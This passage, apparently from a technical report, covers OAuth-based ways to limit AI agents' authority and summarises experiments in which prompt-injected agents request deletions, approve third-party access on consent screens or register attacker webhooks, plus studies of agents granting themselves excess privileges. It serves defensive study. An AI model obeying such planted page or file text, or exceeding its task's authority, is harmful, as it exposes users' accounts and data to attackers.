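The code in step 3 keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it. If the authorization server receives the same code twice, it must refuse the second request and should revoke any tokens it issued for the first.

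The flow assumes a person is operating the browser in step 2. An agent in the user's signed-in browser could click "Approve" itself, so the user should give approval somewhere the agent can't click.

In plain OAuth, a token's scope is a list of words that each service defines for itself. A bank might offer "accounts.read" and "payments.write". An agent with only "payments.write" couldn't change the user's phone number or read old statements, so it is safer than an agent with the session cookie. But it could still pay anyone, up to the bank's limits.

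### A token for the electricity bill

Several extensions to OAuth allow narrower tokens. An access token can be a random string that the service looks up, or it can contain the permissions itself and be signed by the authorization server, like the token below. Its bank is invented, and its layout follows a payment example in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell.

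```
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "sub": "customer-5512",
  "act": { "sub": "https://agent.example/session-81" },
  "iat": 1775238600,
  "exp": 1775239200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "(fingerprint of the client's key)" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://bank.example/bill_payment",
      "actions": ["initiate"],
      "creditorName": "Electricity company",
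      "creditorAccount": { "number": "0042-7781" },
      "amountBelow": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "80.00" },
      "payments": 1
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two lines name the authorization server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. "sub" is the user and "act" is the agent. The two long numbers are times in seconds, and they make the token valid for ten minutes, until 18:00 on 3 April 2026. "cnf" ties the token to a key that the client holds. The last block allows one payment of less than 80 dollars to one account.

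An agent that changed 80 to 8,000 would invalidate the bank's signature, much as it would with a macaroon. A macaroon's holder can narrow it, but a client that wants a narrower version of this token has to request one from the authorization server.

### Payee and amount

Lodderstedt and colleagues think scopes are good enough for a request like "read my profile" but not for "transfer 45 euros to Merchant A". Their extension lets the client's access request in step 1 include a block like the last one in the sample token. The bank then shows the payee and the amount on the consent screen, and the payment service enforces what the user approved.

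Each service defines its own request types and their fields, so our bank would have to invent "amountBelow" and "payments". The payment in Lodderstedt and colleagues' example is for exactly 123.50 euros. With a type like that, the agent would have to read the bill before it could ask for a token, and the user would have to be there to approve the request. A field for a maximum lets the user approve the payment before the agent starts, and then leave.

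An authorization server must refuse a request that contains a field it doesn't know. If the client misspelled "amountBelow", it would get an error instead of a token without a limit.

The client writes the request, so a hijacked agent might get it to name an attacker's account. The user could spot this on the consent screen, but people miss such things. The extension offers a better way by letting the authorization server fill in details while the user is approving the request. In one of its examples, a program requests access to account information without naming an account, and the user picks the accounts. A bank could handle payees the same way: the agent requests permission to pay a bill, and the user picks the electricity company from a list of payees they have paid before. A fake bill in the mailbox could then influence the amount, up to 80 dollars, but not who gets the money.

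Developers can easily grant too much access by accident. If a request lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data "contacts" and "photos", it covers all four combinations. If a program should only read contacts and change photos, the request needs two separate blocks.

There is also no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another, because each service defines what its fields mean. A bank that lets clients exchange a token for a narrower one has to write that comparison itself. Macaroons avoid this problem because an extra caveat can only remove permissions.

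### User and agent

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a client can trade one token for another, and they distinguish two kinds of result. With impersonation, the new token names only the user, and the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, it names both:

```
"sub": "customer-5512",
"act": { "sub": "https://agent.example/session-81" }
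```

To get a token like this, the client sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents the agent. If it sends only the user's token, the result is impersonation. The authorization server decides whether to include the agent's name in the token it issues.

The agent's name appears in the bank's records, whereas a session cookie would identify only the user. This doesn't prevent a bad payment, but the bank could then set rules for agents, such as a lower daily limit, and the user could ask the bank which payments an agent had made.

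A token can also record that one agent handed work to another. If a travel agent passes a booking to a hotel agent, the new token lists the hotel agent as the current actor, with the travel agent nested inside that entry as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues say that a service must base its decision only on the user and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. Under that rule, a hotel couldn't refuse a booking on the grounds that it distrusted the travel agent.

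A client can also use token exchange to get a weaker or shorter-lived token than the one it has. In Jones and colleagues' first example, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

### A token that needs a key

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Fett, Campbell and colleagues cite numerous published attacks that stole tokens from OAuth systems in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. They propose a sender-constrained token, which works only for a holder who can prove possession of a matching secret key.

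The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one. When it asks for a token, it signs a short message, and the authorization server links the token to that key pair. This is what the "cnf" line in the sample does. From then on, the client attaches a newly signed message to every request. For the electricity payment, the message would contain something like this:

```
{
  "jti": "e17Qb20x",
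  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.bank.example/payments",
  "iat": 1775238720,
  "ath": "(fingerprint of the access token)"
}
```

The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token, and that the method, address, time and fingerprint match the request. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signed message. The signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the payee and the amount. The encrypted connection protects these on the way to the bank, and the last block of the token limits which payee and amount are allowed.

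DPoP is much less useful against a hijacked agent. Fett and colleagues describe how a hostile script running inside a web application can't copy the key but can have the application sign requests with it. They see "most likely no feasible defense" at this level beyond keeping such scripts out. Injected text that hijacks an agent can get requests signed in the same way if the agent's software signs whatever the model proposes. Both the token and the signature are then genuine, so only the limits on the payee, the amount and the number of payments protect the user.

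### Expiry and revocation

Hardt's sample token lasts an hour, and the one for the electricity bill lasts ten minutes. A short lifetime does little to limit access if the client also has a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user. Refresh tokens are optional, and for a single bill the bank shouldn't issue one. An agent that pays the bill every month would need one unless the user approved each payment.

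The user can cancel one client's access without affecting the others. The cancellation takes effect immediately if the payment service checks every token it receives with the authorization server. If the service checks only the token's signature, it will accept a cancelled token until the token expires, a delay of at most ten minutes for the sample token.

Jones and colleagues explain that token exchange doesn't tie the new token closely to the old one, so cancelling the old one doesn't automatically cancel the new one. A user might remove one agent's access and leave a second agent with a working token, unless the bank has built a way to pass the cancellation on. This is another reason to give tokens short lifetimes.

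### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI systems use outside tools and data. A bank could run an MCP server with a tool for paying bills, and the agent's software could call that tool without opening a web page. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the version dated 28 July, makes the agent's software the OAuth client and the MCP server the service. A first connection works like this:

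1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and tells the client where to find its authorization server and, ideally, which scopes the call needs.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server. The preferred method is a web address where the client's developer has published its details.
3. The user approves the request through the authorization-code flow. The client also sends a scrambled copy of a fresh secret at the start and the secret itself with the code, which makes a stolen code useless to anyone else.
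4. The client sends the token in a header with every request. It must not put the token in a web address.

The client must also name the MCP server it wants the token for, and that server must not accept or pass on tokens meant for any other server. Without this rule, a malicious weather server could take a token it had received and try it at the bank. Fett and colleagues report that restricting tokens to one service has been "prohibitively cumbersome" for many OAuth systems, so it matters that MCP requires it.

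The rules on scopes are looser. A client should request only the scopes the server specifies for a call, but if the server specifies none, the client requests every scope the server advertises. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and the client requests a new token with the old scopes plus the new ones. The client keeps the old scopes because dropping them could interrupt the agent in the middle of a task. But this means the token's permissions can only grow as the agent works, so an agent that could only read files at first might later be able to edit and delete them. Starting a new session for each task would limit this.

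The same mechanism could produce very narrow tokens. An MCP server may determine the necessary scopes from the details of a request, and a scope can be almost any string the service chooses. If an agent tried to pay $64.20 to the electricity company, the bank's server could refuse and require a scope for exactly that payment, which the user would then see and approve. Under MCP's rules, the bank decides whether to do this.

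The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) don't build on the standards for rich authorization requests, token exchange or DPoP, though optional extensions can add to the rules. A client that did only what the rules require would have a bearer token with a list of scopes. The sample token would lose its "act" and "cnf" lines and its last block, but keep the line that names the service. Authorization is itself optional in MCP, and programs that run on the user's own computer are supposed to get their credentials from their environment instead.

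*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July changes as six refinements with no fundamentally new ideas. One of them makes clients check which authorization server a reply came from. MCP builds on version 13 of OAuth 2.1, an update to OAuth that was still a draft when version 15 appeared in March 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts*.

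### Proposals for agents

People who work on these standards disagree about how much agents need beyond what OAuth already provides. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, argues that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that there is a single handover from one client to one service. Agents that use it unmodified end up replaying the user's own token or holding broad, fixed keys. Tabata thinks less of this is new, because company systems have long used refresh tokens and step-by-step approval for work that continues after the user has left.

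Tabata's view seems right for the electricity bill, where the user is there to approve the payment and there is only one client and one bank. Apart from the fields the bank invented, everything in the sample token comes from existing standards. The review is more convincing on errands in which agents pass work to other agents, because the service at the end of the chain has to decide whether to trust the record of everyone before it.

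*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, describes how agents that use a browser impersonate their users in a way that outside services can't see. It proposes moving to tokens that name both the user and the agent, such as those token exchange can produce.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells a website who the user is. Its ID token, which carries information about the user, would also identify agents. The paper also suggests that a user with several agents could set the rules for all of them in one place. A household with agents for shopping, travel and bills would then not have to repeat each rule at every service, though the services would still have to understand and enforce the rules.

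The OpenID Foundation's paper is mainly about making agents visible to services, while South and colleagues also want to make agents easier for users to control. Neither proposal would make a bank offer a token limited to a single payment.

More detailed proposals appear as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires within six months unless renewed.

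Two early drafts concern the consent screen. Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposes that the client name the agent when it asks for access, so that the user knowingly approves that agent. Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) continued the proposal in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, but it has since lapsed.

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) comes closest to the sample token. The draft specifies how to identify the particular running agent, get the user's consent, tie tokens to one service and one key, and narrow them through token exchange. It adds no new token fields or server addresses, so it is the most promising of these proposals for a bank, whose software may already support its parts.

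Others deal with chains of agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, observes that existing standards describe the "act" entry inconsistently across token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that there are no common rules for preserving and checking a chain through several token exchanges, and they propose six versions. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several extensions to cover chains and keep evidence of what the user agreed to.

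*AI-Auth* (2026) complains that many of these efforts are developing in isolation, and the overlap between the drafts bears this out.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) may matter more to agents than some of the others, though it isn't specifically about them. It would let a service publish its request types in machine-readable form. If a client's token wasn't sufficient, the service could reply with the exact block to ask for. An agent that had never dealt with our bank could then learn how to request one payment under 80 dollars without its developer having studied the bank's documentation.

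The drafts' status, going by their own dates, is as follows:

| Draft | Latest known version | Lapses unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| Thilina and Dissanayaka | 25 August 2025 | Lapsed in February 2026 |
| *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* | February 2026 | About August 2026 |
| McGuinness | 30 April 2026 | 1 November 2026 |
| *AI-Auth* | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | 15 June 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
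| *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* | 6 July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
| Kumar | 30 August 2026 | 3 March 2027 |

None of them is a finished standard, and a bank that adopted one now might have to change its system later.

### Why an agent that clicks can't use the token

Suppose the bank does issue the sample token, and the agent then opens the bank's ordinary payment page in a browser without the user's cookies. The bank's web server looks for a session cookie, doesn't find one and sends back the login form. The agent has valid permission to pay the electricity company, but the page can't accept the token.

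Banks, shops and mail services often have both web pages for people and programming interfaces for other software. The pages check for a cookie, while the interfaces check for a token in a header. When an agent clicks "Pay" on a page, the browser sends the form and any cookies it has for the site, but it doesn't add an access token. A browser extension could add one, but the code behind the page usually wouldn't check for it.

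To use the token, an agent therefore has to stop browsing and call the interface directly, if there is one. This could work very well for the electricity bill. The agent would need the mail service's interface to find the bill and the bank's to pay it, and it wouldn't have to open a page. The weekend in Lisbon is harder, because the agent would need an interface for each airline and hotel it considered.

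There is little direct evidence of how many services have an interface that a private user's agent could use. Anthropic built Claude in Chrome partly because many company tools don't connect to Claude any other way. Companies run and pay for these tools, so small hotels and local electricity companies are unlikely to offer better access. MCP makes an interface easier to offer, but the service still has to set up a server.

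Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their OAuth extension because ordinary scopes were too coarse for payments. They note that several open-banking schemes already have a request type for starting a payment, so payments are among the tasks more likely to have narrow tokens. Gmail's read-only scope, by contrast, covers the whole mailbox. Google Drive has a narrower scope that covers only files the user has opened or created with the program using it. A user could save the bill to Drive and select it for the agent, which would then never see the mailbox. As in the capability approach, the user grants access to the file by choosing it.

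### Turning a token into a restricted web session

The alternative is to get websites to accept narrow permissions on their ordinary pages. Websites already turn tokens into sessions. When a user clicks "Sign in with Google" on a shop's page, the shop receives an ID token identifying the user and opens a session. However, that session gives full access to the user's account with the shop, and the shop isn't told whether an agent will use it.

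A restricted version would need a few more steps:

1. The client gets a token like the sample, with the user's approval.
2. The client sends the token to a special login address on the bank's website.
3. The bank checks the token and opens a session, and it copies the token's limits into the session's record.
4. The agent's browser receives an ordinary session cookie, and the agent can click through the bank's pages as a person would.
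5. Whenever the agent submits something, the bank looks up the session and refuses whatever the limits don't allow.

The OAuth token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues lets a service return something other than an access token, including types of result the service defines itself. A bank could use this to return a code that opens a restricted session. But neither this standard, the other two extensions, nor MCP's rules describe such a session, so each bank would have to design its own and each agent's developer would have to support it.

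Step 5 involves most of the work. Every page that moves money or changes a setting would have to check the limits, including old pages that nobody has touched for years. That is about as much work as writing a full agent sitemap for CELLMATE, but the result would be more dependable because the check would run on the bank's server, where a hijacked agent couldn't skip it by finding an unlisted page. The bank could start with something much cruder, such as a session with read-only access to everything.

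Some websites might need fewer changes. Fett and colleagues describe web applications that run in the browser and act as OAuth clients. The page loads once, and its scripts then send an access token to the service's API with each user action. Such a site could sign the agent in with a narrower token, and the same pages would work except for the buttons that the token didn't cover. Hardt's OAuth specification lets an authorization server grant less access than a client requests if the user wants it to, so the login page could offer a "view only" choice. The agent would need a separate browser profile, because otherwise it could pick up the user's full login to the same site.

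Sites that rely on cookies could instead adopt the macaroon cookies that Birgisson and colleagues suggested, or the separate cookies for reading and writing that Bingler and colleagues described. The website has to make either change itself, and until it does, an agent will need a normal login to use its pages.

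## An experiment replaying the same requests under broad and narrow tokens

It is hard to measure how much a narrow token protects a user, because a model behaves differently from run to run. An agent may do less damage with a narrow token than with a broad one only because the model happened to choose a harmless action that time. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) avoids this problem by recording a single request from a model and submitting it under four kinds of authorization.

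He calls the method paired replay. It measures the model's mistake separately from the damage, while many tests of agents combine the two in a single attack success rate. For example, an agent asked to summarise a file might follow an instruction hidden in it and request the file's deletion. The model has failed, but the service that stores the file can still refuse to delete it.

### One request, four kinds of authorization

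Each run goes like this:

1. The model receives the user's task and a list of tools, and chooses a call that fetches some content, such as a file or an email.
2. The service returns the content along with text from the attacker.
3. The model chooses its next request. The test software records the action, the resource (such as a file or a payee) and any other details.
4. The software restores everything to its state before that request and submits the request under one kind of authorization. It then does the same for the other three.
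5. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and gets one more try. These second tries aren't paired, because by then the model has received different replies.

The broad bearer token identified the user and the task but allowed any action on any resource, much as a session cookie does. The scoped token listed the permitted actions and resources, such as reading report.txt. The sender-constrained token had the same list, but the agent's software also had to prove that it held the matching secret key. In the fourth arrangement, the service sent the token's contents and the request to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a separate program that makes permission decisions, and refused the request unless OPA explicitly allowed it.

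Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios, eight for each combination of four domains (files, calendars, mail and payments) and four attack goals. The goals were destroying data, disclosing it, causing an outside effect such as sending a message, and gaining more authority. He ran every scenario ten times on each of five small open models. In 6,374 runs the model read the attacker's text and then made a valid choice.

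### What the services carried out

| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Harmful share of all valid choices | Executed under each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

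The models made 2,054 requests outside the task, and 1,649 of them went through with the broad token. The other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permission. One, for example, was for a calendar that didn't exist. Hagverdiyev rightly doesn't count those 405 as requests that the narrow tokens stopped.

The zeros are unsurprising because, as Hagverdiyev points out, a service that correctly enforces a list of permitted actions will refuse anything not on it. The more useful result is that whether the same compromised model caused harm depended only on the credential. The narrow arrangements also refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading hostile text.

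None of the second tries did any harm. Qwen3 always responded safely after a refusal, while Mistral did so in only 83 of 154 cases with the scoped token. Doing nothing counted as safe, so these figures don't show how often the user got what they asked for.

Sender-constrained tokens and Open Policy Agent prevented no more harm than the plain scoped token. Nobody stole a token in this experiment, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. In a separate set of checks, the service refused a stolen token when the thief didn't have the key.

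Pairing did not make the measurements more precise, though Hagverdiyev had also expected that benefit. If X is the harm from a request under the broad token and Y the harm from the same request under a narrow one, some of the random variation in X and Y should cancel in X − Y. But Y was always zero, so Var(X − Y) = Var(X). Pairing still guarantees that any difference for a given request comes from the credential.

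### A second test in AgentDojo

In a smaller test, Hagverdiyev ran Llama 3.2 3B on three banking tasks and three calendar tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated services for studying attacks on agents. By AgentDojo's own scoring, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and in none of 24 with the scoped one.

The agent often failed at its tasks even without an attack, completing them in 9 of 24 runs with each token. Under attack, it completed the task in 5 of 24 runs with the broad token and 6 of 24 with the scoped one. Many runs ended in malformed output, and in the refund task the agent never reached the attacker's text. With so few tasks, the result only suggests that the main finding isn't limited to Hagverdiyev's own scenarios.

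### What the experiment leaves out

The main gap is that a researcher supplied the scopes. Each scenario came with the right list of actions and resources, and the model couldn't change it. The tasks were also clearer than people's requests to their own agents usually are. When Claude labelled all 128 scenarios twice, its labels agreed every time on what the task authorised.

The five models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the large models people would probably use as browsing agents. Hagverdiyev also tried two stronger models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Luna made no out-of-scope requests in 253 valid choices and Muse Spark made none in 234, so the scopes had nothing to block. But his attacks were simple fixed instructions, and Mellafe Zuvic's more plausible ones did fool some flagship models. A stronger attack might well have led Luna or Muse Spark to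 make out-of-scope requests for the scopes to block.

The agents also called tools instead of browsing. A request such as "delete report.txt" already names an action and a resource, so it is easy to check against a list. Something like CELLMATE's sitemap would first have to translate a click on a web page into those terms, and most pages would still accept only a cookie.

The main experiment didn't check final answers either. An agent that stayed within its scope might still have given the user a wrong summary. It could also misuse a permitted action. In an earlier pilot, an agent with a narrow scope paid a legitimate bill twice because the scope didn't limit the number of payments.

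### Who should write the scope

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says the unresolved problem is how to turn a task described in ordinary language into something a service can enforce, not which token format to use. Someone has to do this for every task.

Agents are poor at limiting their own privileges, even when nobody is attacking them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice between more and less powerful tools, where the less powerful one was enough. Six violated the principle of least privilege more than 30% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 64.9% of the time.

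Users don't do this well either, at least with general rules. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond its task. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then said yes too often. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, 133 had a person's approval.

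That leaves a separate model that reads the user's request and works out the permissions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggested in 2025 that software convert instructions into structured permissions that people could review. Two later proposals show how this might work, but differ in how narrow the resulting permissions are.

### Matching a task to tools

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) has the authorization server match an agent's access to its task. Normally this server receives the scopes an agent wants but not the reason for them. In the paper's design, a trusted proxy between the user and the agent keeps the user's original words and attaches them to the agent's token request. The server compares the requested scopes with those words and grants only the tools that suit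 the task.

The experiment tested two ways of checking whether a requested tool suits the task. In the first, a model describes the ideal tool for the task, and software finds the available tool with the most similar description. The agent gets the tool it requested only if that tool is the closest match and is similar enough. In the second, a model sees the task and the requested tool and judges whether the tool is appropriate.

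To test them, the researchers collected the tools of 12 MCP servers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write tasks that needed one, two or three of them without naming them. They then simulated requests for tools that the tasks needed and for tools that they didn't. The similarity method almost never granted a wrong tool, but on single-tool tasks it granted only 55% of the right ones. Asking the model directly worked much better for simple tasks:

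| Tools the task needs | Needed tools granted | Unneeded tools granted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | about 7% |
| Two | 82% | about 10% |
| Three | 57% | about 13% |

(The last column follows from the published precision and recall if the test had equal numbers of right and wrong requests, which fits the published accuracy.)

Both kinds of error grow with the number of tools, but refusals of needed tools grow far faster. An agent that lacks one of three needed tools usually can't finish its task. El Helou and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 0.78 for three-tool tasks when they combine the decisions, so the agent would be unable to finish most of these tasks.

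The wording of a request strongly affects which tools the method grants. On a public dataset whose tasks tend to list each step, the same method granted 86% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks. So a user who writes out the steps gets a better scope, though most people use an agent partly to avoid thinking about the steps.

The incorrect requests were picked at random, and four fifths of them came from the same server as the right tool. A hijacked agent would choose the extra tool that looked most plausible, so the 7% figure is probably too low for a real attack. El Helou and colleagues leave testing such choices to future work.

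A newer classifier has similar trouble. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model on 500 example office tasks to predict which of 15 permissions each task needs, then tested it on 100 more. It granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and left out at least one necessary permission in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a few examples in its prompt, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Neither model met both of the conditions Noyan had set beforehand for a usable system, which were leaving out a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and having a precision of at least 0.90.

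Even so, the classifier did much better than fixed permissions for each department. Noyan weighted permissions by how dangerous they are and found that department limits alone removed 27.9% of the total. The classifier raised this to 84.4%, although that figure includes permissions it should have granted. Noyan warns that if an attacker can influence the task description, the classifier will grant the extra permissions the description appears to need. The trusted proxy in El Helou and colleagues' design addresses this by capturing the user's words before the agent reads anything else.

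Both systems choose tools but ignore the values the agent passes to them, so even a perfect match would protect the electricity payment no better than the plain "payments.write" scope. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) mentions CAPMAS, a system that combines this kind of matching with macaroons, which could in principle limit those values.

### Deriving the exact call

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, want each service to work out the precise call it should expect, including the payee and the amount. They object that even a narrow scope can't express "a quarter of my Citi balance", because nobody knows the number when the user approves the task. Their system, PAuth, works like this:

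1. The user reviews the task and signs its text, and the agent's software sends it to every service involved.
2. Each service runs a language model that translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model reads the task and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so injected text there can't reach it.
3. Ordinary software reduces the program to the part that determines the service's own call. Sharma and colleagues call this a slice.
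4. During the task, each service signs the results it returns and records how it produced them.
5. When the agent makes a call, the service recalculates the expected values from the signed results. If the call matches, it goes ahead. Otherwise the service asks the user.

Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of the user's Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over 1,000 dollars. Chase's slice would look roughly like this:

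```
let balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(user, citi_account, balance / 4)
```

If Citi reports $1,200, a transfer of $300 to Citi goes through. A transfer of $301, or of $300 to anyone else, triggers a question that states the amount and recipient. Together, the slices form a task envelope that services can check.

To test PAuth, the researchers built a benchmark from AgentDojo's tasks and some shopping tasks of their own. They also wrote 634 bad calls that changed an amount or recipient, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. When the tasks were clearly worded, PAuth let all 100 finish without asking the user anything, and it stopped all 634 bad calls by asking the user a question. The services in Hagverdiyev's experiment instead refused outright.

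With AgentDojo's original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks finished without a question. One of the other 29 was to check and update next month's rent payment, but the wording left out the new rent. Sharma and colleagues' clearer version gives it as 1,200. In ordinary use, the agent would have to find that figure, perhaps in an email, and propose a rewritten task for the user to sign.

An attacker can therefore still try to influence the task before the user signs it. For the electricity bill, the payee and the amount come from an email that a language model has to interpret. PAuth never treats such values as settled, so the bank would ask the user about the payment. If the agent read the email first and put the payee into the task, the user would see it highlighted and have to approve it there. In both cases a fake bill succeeds if the user doesn't check the account number. Sharma and colleagues'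 design relies on the user carefully reviewing every task, and Yan's study of users suggests that this is a lot to expect of them. PAuth does ask less often, though, and it shows the exact values when it asks.

The electricity company could remove the need to ask by running a service that returned a signed copy of the bill. This closely resembles the macaroon's third-party caveat, so Sharma and colleagues are a little unfair when they describe caveats as constraints fixed at delegation.

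### Which mistakes are dangerous

Tool matching routinely makes dangerous mistakes, since anyone who hijacks the agent can use every unneeded tool it grants. Sharma and colleagues argue that PAuth's mistakes are nearly always harmless. If the service's model mistranslates the task, the resulting rule would let a bad payment through only if it happened to match the attacker's account number. Usually the user would get an unnecessary question instead.

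This is convincing for payees and fixed amounts, but less so for conditions. If the model left "if it is under 80 dollars" out of the rules, the bank might accept a payment of 92 dollars with no coincidence needed. The researchers tested attacks that skipped conditions, but only against correct rules. Two of them inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors, which is good evidence for clear tasks of this size but weak evidence for vaguer ones.

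*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises a different benchmark, which tested how well ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, could work out in advance which permissions a task needed. The models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't, and they made more errors when requests were incomplete. PAuth avoids much of this by asking the user when the request doesn't specify a value, while a tool matcher has to guess.

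PAuth achieves its precision by sending every service the full text of the task, which reduces the user's privacy. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks for the cheapest item under 80 dollars, so the shop learns the budget before it quotes a price. El Helou and colleagues' design shows the task text only to the authorization server.

It also requires each service to run a language model, which costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, and to install software that checks every call. If a website won't do this, a company can run a proxy that checks calls for it and holds the OAuth tokens, but anyone who took over the proxy would have those tokens. A matcher requires changes only to the proxy and the authorization server, and the services keep accepting ordinary tokens.

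Many errands need neither derived permissions nor a tool matcher. For example, the bank could issue the sample token for the electricity bill without a model interpreting the request. Deriving permissions is worthwhile when a value depends on something the agent will find out later, such as a balance or the cheapest price. A tool matcher might be good enough for tasks that only read harmless information, where one unneeded tool does little damage.

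The OAuth standards don't yet have a place to record the task itself. *OAuth Mission*, an IETF draft from July 2026, would give the approved task its own record, so that an authorization server could tie each token to it and stop issuing new ones when the user cancels the task. The draft leaves checks on individual actions to a separate layer for agents whose actions have serious consequences.

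## An experiment in which browser agents approve access for third parties

A token with narrow permissions protects a user only if the user decided what it allows. In OAuth, users make that decision on a consent screen, but an agent in the user's signed-in browser can approve access there itself. Hossen tested how easily text on a web page can get an agent to give that approval.

Criminals already use consent phishing against people. They register an application with a large provider and lure signed-in users into approving its request on the provider's genuine consent screen. SquareX's *3 Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* (2025) describes the same attack on Comet. The user asked Comet to research startups and share the summary through a document-sharing site. Comet picked the attacker's site from the search results and chose to sign in with Google. On Google's real consent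 page, it let the site read and send the user's email and download all their Drive files. The site did share the document, so the user had little reason to be suspicious. SquareX sells browser security, and it gives one demonstration without any counts.

Limiting the agent's own access doesn't limit this damage, because the third party keeps the access it was granted after the agent's task ends. An agent signed in for ten minutes could give a third party access for months. In principle, an agent whose token has limited permissions could also approve a token with broader permissions for itself, though Hossen didn't test that.

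### Two pages that ask for access

Hossen ran a web server on his own computer and gave each party its own host name, so the browser treated them as separate origins. The agents used browser-use, an open-source kit, with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. They read pages as text, without screenshots, and their prompt contained nothing about security. The server had no login step and treated every request as coming from the signed-in user.

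In the consent test, the user asked for a summary of a page about a billing export. An attacker had added a two-sentence note to the page, claiming that an access review was holding up the export and linking to the review. The link led to a consent page on another site, where an application named Billing Export Helper requested access to an account named Billing Workspace. The page showed the requested scope as an identifier containing the word "privileged", and its only button was labeled "Approve access".

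The other test used a webhook, which is a web address that a service sends a message to whenever something happens in an account. The user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. The attacker's note in the guide gave the address of an outside server, which would receive the account's billing events once the agent registered the address. This user had delegated the setup work but hadn't chosen where the billing data should go.

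Neither note told the agent to disregard its task. Hossen also ran three controls:

- **Harmless page.** The task stayed the same, but the page contained an innocent note.
- **Authorised action.** The user's task itself asked for the approval or the registration and gave its details.
- **Near miss.** The user's task authorised the same application, but for a different account from the one on the consent page.

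The server recorded each approval or registration that went through, so the results don't depend on what the agents reported. It issued no tokens and sent no billing events.

### What the agents approved

| | Consent grants completed | Webhooks registered |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's note, no defence | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
| Attacker's note, with a check at the service | 0 of 53 | 0 of 17 |
| Task names the action, with the check | 53 of 53 | 20 of 20 |
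| Harmless page | 0 of 72 | 0 of 20 |

Without a defence, the unauthorised action completed in all 73 attack runs. Hossen also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three versions of the consent page, including one that asked the reader to review the details before approving. The agent approved the request in all 30 of those runs.

None of the 92 runs with a harmless page sent a request. The 72 consent runs had no link to the access review, so they mostly show that the agents don't go looking for things to approve. The 20 webhook runs are a fairer comparison, because the harmless integration guide kept its link to the settings page.

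A perfect score in a small group leaves the true success rate uncertain. If all n runs succeed, the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.025^(1/n), which is 69% for ten runs and 48% for five. These intervals also cover only repeats of the same page with the same note, so they don't show how the agents would respond if either changed.

### A written policy in the prompt

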